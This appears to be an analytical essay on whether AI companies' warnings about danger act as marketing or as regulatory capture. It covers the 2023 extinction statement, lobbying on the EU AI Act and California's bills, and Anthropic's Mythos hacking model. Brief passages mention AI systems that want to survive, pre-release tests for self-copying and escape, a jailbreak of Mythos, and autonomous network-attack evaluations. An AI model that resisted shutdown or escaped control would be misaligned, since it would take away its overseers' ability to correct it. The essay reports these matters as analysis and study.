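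The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats an industry's inflated claims about itself and merely changes the tone from hopeful to frightened. His MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article for managers, *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, compares two statements made when ChatGPT was new. Sam Altman had said that AI would eclipse the agricultural, industrial and internet revolutions combined. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, wanted a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems because it saw them as a threat to humanity. Vinsel thought both sides were promoting "feverish visions" far from what businesses could reliably do with the tools. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) adds that academics who speak about extinction in good faith can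 unintentionally promote the companies' interests.

Criti-hype is easiest to see when a product doesn't work. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, discusses Faception, an Israeli company that claims it can identify terrorists from photographs of their faces. A critic who warns that this gives governments a terrifying power has conceded that the software works. Sharma therefore wants campaigners to start by saying that the software can't identify terrorists.

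That advice doesn't suit a product that does work. A true warning can advertise a product just as well as a false one. In April 2026, Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* pointed out that Anthropic's newly announced Mythos model could find unknown vulnerabilities in decades-old software, and concluded that the chief executives had been honest about new risks. (The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

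The linguist Emily Bender doubts that the companies deserve even this much credit. Thomas Germain's BBC article *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (April 2026) quotes her calling their warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to UW Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Like Kayser-Bril, she thinks such warnings distract from present harms, to which she adds environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. Her objection that the claims are unsubstantiated is strongest when a company withholds a model, because outsiders then have to take the company's word. Once a model is on sale, customers can try it on real work and learn far more about it than they could from any warning.

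Newport calls the practice "doom trolling". He imagines Ford publishing a glossy report saying that its F-150 trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about it because less cautious carmakers exist. He finds this absurd and says Anthropic did much the same when it published a report about AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control.

The comparison with Ford is a good test of the advertising theory, because a risk of fire wouldn't attract customers and has nothing to do with how well a truck carries a load. GPT-2's danger was different, since a program that writes convincing fake news can presumably also write convincing advertisements. Similarly, a model that can break into computers can help its owner find weak points before a thief does. In these cases the dangerous ability is also the useful one, so a warning about it also advertises the product. A warning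 that a model may ignore its instructions is more like a warning about fire, since customers want software that does what they ask.

An essay in Quanta Magazine argues that companies tell stories about AI systems that want to survive because the stories make the technology look powerful, but that a program that really cared about its survival would sometimes refuse work to save energy. Such stories should put off buyers who think this through, but many probably don't and just remember that the machine sounded clever.

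The timing of some warnings also counts against the idea that executives invented them to sell a product. In 2015, years before OpenAI had anything to sell, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He could have believed this and later found that saying so was good for business.

### Experiments on warnings and sales

Researchers have tested whether warnings put customers off, though with products such as cigarettes and television programmes. *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (Steinhart, Carmon and Trope, 2013) reports four experiments in Israel. In the first, 71 smokers saw an advertisement for a new brand of cigarettes, with or without a health warning, and could order packs at $2 each. Half expected delivery within a day and half in three months. The second experiment offered 74 women an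 artificial sweetener, either straight after the advertisement or two weeks later. In another, 76 men rated a drug for hair loss, either at once or after two weeks, and half had seen a warning that the drug often caused weight gain.

| Average result | Soon, no warning | Soon, warning | Later, no warning | Later, warning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cigarette packs ordered | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 5.16 |
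| Sweetener packages ordered | 5.50 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 2.92 |
| Rating of hair-loss drug (out of 7) | 4.29 | 3.17 | 3.35 | 4.94 |

The warning put people off when the advertisement, the decision and the product came close together, but attracted them when there was a delay between them. Steinhart and colleagues think the delay makes people think less about the particular side effects, while they still consider the advertisement honest. The men's answers about the hair-loss drug fit this explanation. Immediately afterwards, they trusted both versions of the advertisement about equally, but two weeks later they rated the trustworthiness of the version with the warning 4.88 out of 7 and the version without it 3.35.

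In the remaining experiment, all 34 men saw a warning about an erectile-dysfunction drug. Those who expected it to go on sale the following year found it more attractive than those who expected it soon. The pattern surprised specialists. The researchers showed the cigarette advertisement to 23 marketing professors, who thought opinions of the product were more likely to worsen over time than improve.

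These were small experiments, with fewer than 20 people in a typical group. The average of 5.16 packs had a standard deviation of 7.38, and since nobody can order fewer than zero packs, a few people must have ordered far more than that. Florêncio and Herley found the same weakness in surveys of cybercrime. The sweetener results suggest that warning people was a poor sales strategy overall, because the advertisement without a warning sold an average of 5.50 packages immediately, nearly twice as many as the one with a warning sold after two weeks.

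Three experiments on violent television programmes by Brad Bushman and Angela Stack (1996) suggest another way for a warning to attract people. According to Wren's summary in *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*, warning labels made people more interested in watching, especially when the warning came from the US Surgeon General. The effect was particularly strong in people who dislike being told what to do. A label that only said a film contained violence attracted less interest than one that also advised viewers to use discretion. Gosselt et al. (2012), in *Litmus Test of the Forbidden Fruit Effect*, cite an overview which found that warnings and high age ratings attract children from 8 to 17 but may put off younger ones.

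Advertisers can also gain by admitting a fault. In 2006, the marketing researcher Martin Eisend combined earlier studies of such advertisements and found that admitting a fault generally makes the advertiser more credible and the product more appealing. But these advertisements usually admit a weakness in something unimportant while praising what matters most. A paint company might admit that it offers few colours while boasting that its paint lasts twenty years, but it would not admit that the paint might poison people. The average benefit may also be smaller than Eisend found, because Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025) found that correcting for bias in this kind of research lowers the estimated effect of advertising in general.

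### How far the experiments apply to AI

A company that cancels its chatbot subscription after a warning about human extinction still faces almost the same danger, because everyone else's models are still running. Buyers therefore have little selfish reason to stay away, and such a warning should deter them less than the cigarette warning deterred smokers, who could protect themselves from cancer by quitting. This favours the advertising theory, and it also means that steady sales after such a warning don't prove that customers disbelieved it.

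Other dangers do fall on the buyer, such as a model leaking a client's files or deleting a database. The experiments suggest that a company choosing a model for immediate use would be wary of these. For nine months people could read about the full GPT-2 but not get it from OpenAI, which resembles the condition with a delay, where warnings made products more attractive. A business that can try a model immediately is closer to the smokers who expected delivery the next day.

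AI companies chose to issue their warnings, whereas people usually assume that cigarette makers are required to. Steinhart and colleagues tried to test whether this matters, but most participants in their pilot studies didn't believe that the warning was voluntary. A voluntary warning could seem more honest or like a trick, so the experiments don't show whether an AI company's warning would attract customers or put them off.

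Bushman and Stack's result is harder to apply to AI software. Fans of violent television can use warning labels to find the violence they want, and the warnings come from an authority that seems to be limiting their freedom. A hospital's purchasing department is unlikely to buy software out of defiance. Curious individuals might, and withholding GPT-2 may have made some programmers keener to build their own.

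### Advertising, polls and softer language in 2026

Anthropic ran a television commercial with frightening images during the July 2026 World Cup quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a burning house at the start and what looked like facial-recognition software scanning a crowd. One voice asked whether people could trust AI. Another asked, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?", just before a shot of a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The slogan was "There's hope in hard questions." Many viewers mocked the commercial online, and Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire.

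Anthropic paid to show its commercial during a World Cup match, so it must have thought that acknowledging fear would help its reputation. But the commercial mainly advertised Anthropic's conscience, not the strength of its models. Like Eisend's advertisements, it admitted a fault, in this case one of the whole industry, and then offered the company's seriousness as the answer. Landymore took it as an attempt to persuade viewers that Anthropic were the good guys. If that worked, it would win customers from other AI companies without making anyone more enthusiastic about AI.

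The public is not keen on AI. A survey that Platformer cited in April found that most American voters expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to do mostly harm. In a 2025 Pew survey, most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Platformer, like Fast Company Middle East, partly blames the executives' own warnings.

Such polls show that alarm has not made AI popular, but they are weak evidence about sales, because people buy things they disapprove of and the biggest customers are businesses. Employers may take a forecast of lost jobs, which threatens employees, as a sign that the product can do the work of expensive staff.

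OpenAI seemed to want a calmer tone that spring. After a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in April, Altman wrote that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric", though in the same post he called fear of AI justified. Within days Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff in a memo that Anthropic had built its story on "fear, restriction" and rule by a small elite, and that OpenAI's positive message would win. The person responsible for OpenAI's sales evidently didn't think fear was the best way to sell. But by September Altman was again publicly calling his company's models dangerous.

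At the time of Dresser's complaint, Anthropic's latest reported revenue was running at $30 billion a year and OpenAI's at $25 billion. Dresser said Anthropic's figure was $8 billion too high because it included money passed on to Amazon and Google, which would bring it down to $22 billion. Platformer couldn't confirm the $8 billion, but reported that Anthropic was closing in on OpenAI's share of business customers. So Anthropic was doing well with these customers even though its gloomier warnings might have scared them away. They may have liked the warnings, or ignored them and bought Anthropic's model because it wrote better code.

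## The 2023 extinction statement and the request for licences

A warning that wins no customers can still benefit a company if it leads to favourable laws. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the United States Senate to require licences for the most powerful AI models. Two weeks later he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked AI with nuclear war as a danger to humanity. Critics suspected the companies of wanting rules that would burden smaller rivals, or of drawing attention away from harm their products were already doing. The companies' later conduct gives only limited support to the suspicion about rivals, and experiments with members of the public count against the one about distraction. OpenAI did, however, resist several rules that would have applied to it directly.

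### What Altman asked for

The hearing on 16 May 2023 opened with a recording of Senator Richard Blumenthal's voice, which software had cloned, reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. According to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, Altman testified that the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools vastly outweighed their risks, but that governments would have to step in as models grew more powerful. When Senator John Kennedy demanded specific reforms, Altman proposed:

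- a new agency that would license any project above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away;
- tests that a model must pass before release, for example to see whether it can copy itself and escape;
- audits by independent experts.

Altman thought the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence was by the amount of computing that went into them. He preferred to decide by dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating people's beliefs. He told another senator that licences weren't meant for what models could do in 2023. He also wanted to spare startups, independent researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use and alter. "The regulatory pressure should be on us," he said, and on Google and the few other leaders.

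Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them. Altman told Kennedy that he owned no equity in OpenAI. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who testified beside Altman and has often criticised the industry, said Altman's fears were sincere. But Marcus also warned of regulatory capture through rules so burdensome that only big companies could follow them.

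Six days after the hearing, OpenAI called for an international authority as well. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the authority would inspect systems above a capability threshold, require audits and restrict how widely companies could deploy those systems.

### Who signed the statement

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence statement on 30 May. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." More than 300 people had signed by then, according to CIO Dive.

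The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page displays 50 notable signatories. Twenty of them held posts at companies that build AI models, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. About as many held university posts. They included Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto, the two most cited computer scientists, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig, another signatory. Professors from Chinese universities also signed.

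The sceptic's argument for discounting warnings from interested parties applies to the executives but is much weaker against the professors. Some academics do have stakes in AI companies, and one signatory, David Silver, worked for both Google DeepMind and University College London. But Hinton had just left his job at Google. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reports that he left mainly so that he could criticise the company freely. Resigning was stronger evidence of sincerity than signing a one-sentence statement that proposed no rule and bound nobody.

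Many people in the technology industry didn't join in the alarm, although they should have gained from it if it served the whole industry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader of Meta had signed, and CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon. Scott signed, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer that June that he was not at all worried about the arrival of AI with human-level general abilities. Anyone who thinks the warnings were a business strategy has to explain why it appealed to OpenAI and Anthropic but not to most of the richest companies with an interest in AI.

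### Bootleggers and Baptists

The best-known explanation of why a company might want regulation comes from the economist Bruce Yandle. In 1976 he took a government job reviewing proposed regulations, and was surprised to find that some companies were afraid he would get rid of costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he compared these companies to bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally. Bootleggers support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because the laws shut down their competitors, and Baptists support the same laws because they object to drinking. Politicians can satisfy both groups while citing only the Baptists' reasons.

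Yandle's theory explains who supports a rule, but the danger it addresses can still be real. DuPont, for example, hoped to profit from limits on gases that were destroying the ozone layer.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in a June 2023 essay, in a section called "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI" (Andreessen, 2023). He thought some executives were promoting fear because they would earn more in a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023). In a podcast described in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate* (Confino, 2023), he said that an AI company would need fleets of lawyers and former officials just to stay in business. He also said the largest companies wanted protection from open-source models. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, declined to name the companies he meant.

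Andreessen had interests of his own. His firm invests in startups, and he sat on the board of Meta, which was releasing models that others could download. By his own reasoning, he could be a bootlegger for the other side, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

Altman's exemption for small developers only partly answers that argument. Suppose a licence costs $50 million in testing, legal fees and delay. A startup well below the threshold would pay nothing, and an established company with $10 billion to spend would lose 0.5% of it. A challenger with $200 million that is about to cross the threshold would lose 25%. The licence could therefore stop a medium-sized company from catching up with OpenAI, even though two students could still build a small model.

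Licensing could also favour companies that keep their models on their own servers. If an agency withdrew a licence, OpenAI could switch its model off, but Meta couldn't recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. That may be a good safety reason to treat the two differently, and doing so would also help OpenAI's business. When Senator Cory Booker asked about power concentrating in a few companies, Altman saw dangers and benefits, one benefit being that the government would have fewer developers to watch.

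Congress never created the licensing agency, so nobody can measure whom it would have hurt. But the companies took positions on rules that legislators did draft.

### Which rules the companies supported

OpenAI had been lobbying on the European Union's AI Act since the year before Altman's testimony. The Act gives systems classed as "high risk" strict duties, such as human oversight and transparency, and officials were considering putting general-purpose models in that class. Documents that the European Commission released to Perrigo for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) show that OpenAI opposed this. Three of its employees met officials in Brussels in June 2022, and in September the company sent them a seven-page paper. In it, OpenAI wrote of the model it was then selling, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system."

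The paper opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if people might mistake its text or images for human work. OpenAI thought labelling such material was enough. It also wanted exemptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions, and permission to make safety updates without waiting for a long official assessment. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and the suggestion that general-purpose systems were inherently high risk. It gave the makers of powerful models a shorter list of duties.

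Perrigo doesn't establish that OpenAI caused these changes, since Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing. OpenAI replied that officials had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The company could consistently think that GPT-3 was fairly harmless and that a later model might be catastrophic. But this combination of views was very convenient for OpenAI, because it meant strict rules for products it hadn't yet built and lighter ones for products it was already selling. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that the company boasted about its safety measures but objected when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum.

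California's 2024 bill SB 1047 was a fairer test, because it dealt with catastrophes. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have spared most startups, as Altman had asked. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

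OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic first asked legislators to weaken it, especially by limiting the state's power to punish a developer before any harm had occurred. After legislators made some of these changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it. Swoboda and colleagues note that he worried about the burden on California's AI companies and thought that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

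OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is evidence that it didn't want just any rule that raised the cost of building advanced models. But the opposition is also consistent with wanting protection from competitors, because the bill wouldn't have required new rivals to get a licence, while OpenAI would have faced audits and lawsuits. A company that wanted a barrier against competitors would have had good reason to prefer Altman's licensing proposal.

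The argument for federal rules would be more convincing if OpenAI had kept pressing for strict ones. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked instead for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down," according to Fortune (2025). By September 2026 he was again calling for independent testing before release.

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI suggested that California treat a company as compliant if it had accepted similar European rules or a testing agreement with the federal government.

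| Rule | Whom it would have bound | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's licences (2023) | Developers of future models above a capability threshold | OpenAI proposed them |
| "High-risk" class for general-purpose models in the EU (2022) | Makers of models already on sale | OpenAI, Microsoft and Google opposed it |
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic cautiously favoured the amended bill |
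| SB 53 (2025, now law) | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Anthropic supported it; OpenAI wanted other rules to count as compliance |

David Sacks, the critic of the "Doomer Industrial Complex", accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulators and of harming startups through state laws. SB 53 is a poor example of that, because its revenue threshold puts the main burden on Anthropic and its largest competitors. Still, Anthropic's endorsement of the law was only a modest sign of sincerity. The company already published a safety policy, so a law that made its competitors do the same would add little to its own burden and remove any advantage they gained by doing less.

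### Money for candidates

Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It supports candidates who prefer a single national approach to AI over separate state laws. In an essay on its political programme, a16z again used Yandle's comparison and argued that the groups seeking regulation combine idealists with opportunists who know they are protecting their market share. Yet Brockman, president of the best-known established AI company, was one of the largest donors on a16z's own side. He gave his own money, so the donation isn't an official OpenAI position, but it is hard to reconcile with a plan by OpenAI's leaders to use regulation against startups.

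Meta put tens of millions of dollars into political groups of its own. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's $20 million donation is better evidence of sincerity than a signature, though it was only about six hours of revenue at the annual rate of $30 billion that the company reported that spring. The donation also drew opposition from a much richer group and from allies of the president, which is a risk for a company that wants government contracts. An insincere company could have avoided that risk by giving nothing. But Anthropic could also hope for rules that suited it, so the donation is better evidence that the company wanted regulation than that it was right about the danger.

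The simple version of Andreessen's theory, in which the leading companies frighten legislators to get a cartel, fits the record badly. The companies disagreed with one another, and most of them fought the strictest rule that came close to passing. OpenAI's behaviour looks more like an ordinary company's, since it was most supportive of regulation when the rules were furthest from passing.

### Distant dangers and present harms

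Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a European research and campaign group, in April 2026, Kayser-Bril argued that a company that dislikes regulation could still benefit if talk of extinction drew legislators' attention away from present harms. He pointed out that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 didn't list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. That September, Ursula von der Leyen used the extinction statement's wording and, seconds later, praised the industry's voluntary rules.

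Kayser-Bril thinks Musk had used the same trick in 2013, when he promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary system of passenger capsules, to derail a plan for high-speed trains in California. But an obvious alternative explanation for the shift in what politicians discussed in 2023 is that ChatGPT had just come out and shown millions of people how quickly AI was improving.

Altman's hearing also fits the theory poorly. He had come to ask for future models to be licensed, but the senators mostly questioned him about elections, copyright, privacy, children and jobs. Near the end, Marcus said they had hardly talked about long-term risks. Altman said it was appropriate to spend most of the time on current risks, but he wanted the senators to discuss long-term ones too.

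In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the theory on the public in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which already worried them much more.

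This is good evidence that worrying about one danger doesn't make people worry less about another. But it is easier for a reader to worry about two dangers than for a parliamentary committee to hold hearings on both at once. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the result leaves open what happens to research funding and regulators' attention. A few headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of lobbying.

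Swoboda and colleagues examined the institutional side of the argument by dividing it into four supposed effects of talk about extinction: hype and investment grow, executives who want to regulate themselves dominate policy debates, companies steer discussion towards the future, and politicians write laws for future AI instead of today's. For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

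The researchers found little evidence for most of these links. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this growth better than talk of extinction does. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing down risks. The researchers also doubt that frightening people about the future is a safe way to avoid regulation, since frightened voters might demand more of it immediately.

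One of their arguments is weaker. OpenAI employees had complained to regulators that the company's contracts stopped them from reporting safety risks, and the researchers take this as a sign that OpenAI suppressed talk of danger instead of exploiting it. But a company could do both, by talking about dangers in general while keeping quiet about its own failures. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction risk, so he has an interest in rejecting the accusation, though readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

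The researchers concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased material from a model's training data may reduce discrimination without making a far more capable model any safer, and money spent on one problem isn't available for the other. But they found no sign that politicians had stopped addressing present harms. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed the one about catastrophes.

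## Claude Mythos and the sale of defence against one's own model

In April 2026 Anthropic warned about its own AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and offered protection against it on the same day. The model could break into software better than nearly all human experts. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair their own weaknesses first. OpenAI's Sam Altman compared this to selling a shelter from one's own bomb. Outsiders' tests have since confirmed much of the warning, and rival models followed so quickly that Anthropic can't be the only source of the danger. The warning may also have hurt the company. In June the American government restricted two of Anthropic's models on national security grounds, and Anthropic switched them off for everybody for more than two weeks.

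### An offer to selected defenders

In its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

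Programmers had already fixed these flaws. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known, without helping hackers in the meantime.

Project Glasswing, the programme for using the model in defence, had Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks as launch partners. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. After the free period, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote. British government testers let the model use up to 100 million tokens on one simulated attack, which would cost at most $12,500 at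 those prices.

Anthropic's $100 million in free credits would have come to about $2 million for each of the first 50 or so organisations if divided equally. The offer was generous, though it also resembled the free trials that software companies often give in the hope that customers will come to depend on the product. Anthropic valued the credits at its own selling price, so they probably cost it less than $100 million.

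The announcement contained some familiar sales material. Anthropic estimated that cybercrime might cost the world $500 billion a year, a figure as shaky as the antivirus companies' estimates, though it admitted that the cost was hard to estimate. It also called the new hacking abilities another reason for America and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, a policy that would benefit Anthropic as an American developer.

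Anthropic could have given the same organisations access quietly, since repairing Linux doesn't require a polished web page or a list of famous partners. Publicity could help businesses outside the programme, which needed to know that they should install security updates faster, but it also advertised the model.

According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the start of June, when the company invited about 150 more organisations to join.

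### The bomb shelter and the protection racket

Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" on 21 April in *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, an episode of the podcast Core Memory, and compared it to building a bomb and then selling people a shelter from it. He runs OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, which released its own new model, GPT-5.5, two days later. OpenAI had also once withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse. By June it too was offering its best hacking model only to approved defenders, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). OpenAI may have restricted the model because it had come to think the danger was real, or because it had seen that the marketing worked.

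The sociologist Charles Tilly had made the same charge more precisely, against governments. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), he pointed out that Americans use the word "protection" both for the shelter a powerful friend provides and for the money a local strongman takes from merchants to spare them damage he threatens to do. Tilly defined a racketeer as someone who produces a danger and sells the shield against it. A legitimate protector provides a shield people need but has little control over whether the danger appears, and ideally charges no more than his competitors. The distinction depends on whether the threat is real and whether it comes from a source other than the protector.

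Unlike a racketeer who breaks the windows of shopkeepers who won't pay, Anthropic didn't threaten anyone. It never suggested that it would use Mythos against organisations that stayed out of Glasswing, or give it to hackers if too few joined. It reported the flaws in Linux and OpenBSD to their maintainers, so anyone who used those systems got the fixes without paying Anthropic.

But a seller can meet Tilly's definition without making threats. Tilly thought a government was running a protection racket if the dangers it guarded against were "consequences of its own activities". By that standard, a tannery that pollutes a river and sells water filters to the villages downstream is running a protection racket. Anthropic did build Mythos, and existing software flaws became more dangerous once a machine could find and exploit them cheaply.

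Keeping the model private didn't remove the risk either. In April, outsiders used information from a data breach to access it without permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

Two facts weaken the comparison with the tannery. Other people had written the faulty code, often decades before, and a human expert could in principle have attacked it at any time. Anthropic also attributed the model's hacking skill to its general skill at writing and understanding programs, which is what most customers pay for. Anthropic therefore had a good commercial reason to build Mythos even if nobody bought it for defence, unlike a racketeer, who creates a danger to sell protection from it.

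### How real the danger was

Early sceptics had little evidence to judge by because they couldn't try the model. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a reader who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" because it was unclear under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped it.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body with no model to sell, did get access, and it reported its first results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In exercises where a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any expert-level task before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated company network it had built. Taking over the network requires 32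 steps, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

These networks were easier targets than most real ones because nobody was defending them and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended businesses once it had access to their networks, but the institute couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

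In May the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the model. The research group Epoch AI then reviewed all the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

| Measure | Mythos Preview, early version | Mythos Preview, version given to partners | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Completed the 32-step attack | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
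| Completed a second simulated attack | none | 3 of 10 | none |
| Months ahead of the earlier trend | – | 7 (range 3–13) | 3 (range 1–5) |

The version of Mythos Preview that the partners used did better on all three measures, although ten attempts are too few to rule out luck in the first row and the ranges in the last row overlap. Epoch AI thinks people who called Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5 had mostly seen results either for the early version or from tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

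To get the figures in the last row, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one scale and compared each model with the steady improvement since early 2025. Most of these tests measured how well a model could write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a known flaw. Finding the flaw is a separate skill, and Anthropic had announced a leap in both.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given away up to $100 million worth of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. AISLE, a security startup, claims that even small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised. That lends some support to this possibility, but recognising a flaw is easier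 than finding it among millions of lines of code.

Security researchers who used Mythos Preview disagreed about how good it was. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought it was as good as elite human researchers but saw no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks reported that models like it, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in less than three weeks. The company sells security products and was a launch partner, so it had reason to be enthusiastic. In curl, a program for transferring data that is maintained by volunteers, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. However, curl had already been checked with several AI scanners, and most software has had far less scrutiny.

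Anthropic was right that Claude Mythos was much better at exploiting flaws, but may have overstated how much better it was at finding them. Any overstatement was small compared with McAfee's trillion-dollar total. Anthropic's warning was also specific enough for a government laboratory to test within weeks, unlike McAfee's total.

### Whether rivals would have created the same danger

Anthropic predicted in April that other developers would soon have similar models. Fortune dates GPT-5.5's release to sixteen days later, and the model did as well on the 32-step attack as the early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI estimates that if progress had kept to its earlier trend, some model would have reached Mythos Preview's level about seven months later than it did, around November 2026, which gives a rough idea of how much difference Anthropic made.

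OpenAI may have needed less time than that. In June an updated model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known flaws, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 83.8%. But Epoch AI suspects that the best models are near the highest score the test allows, so these scores can't show which model was better.

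Anthropic therefore had some control over when the danger appeared but little over whether it would. This makes it closer to Tilly's legitimate protector than Altman's bomb comparison suggests. A defender who repaired his software with Mythos in April was also safer from whatever OpenAI or a Chinese developer released in the autumn.

Every developer can use this defence, which weakens it. OpenAI and Anthropic could each say that the other would have built such a model anyway. The trend that made the danger look inevitable is just what these companies did while competing with one another. Tilly's definition fits the industry as a whole much better than it fits any one developer, because the developers together produce the danger and several now sell protection against it.

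Tilly also describes a less obvious kind of profit, which the economic historian Frederic Lane called protection rent. If a merchant pays his prince 10 pounds for protection at sea and a foreign competitor pays his own prince 15, the merchant gains 5 pounds. Glasswing may have given its partners a similar advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use Mythos Preview in April, while a small security firm outside the programme had to compete with them using weaker tools. Axios observed that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. In *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic’s Project Glasswing and the ‘AI Avengers’*, Singh warned that the group could break antitrust law and become a front for a cartel.

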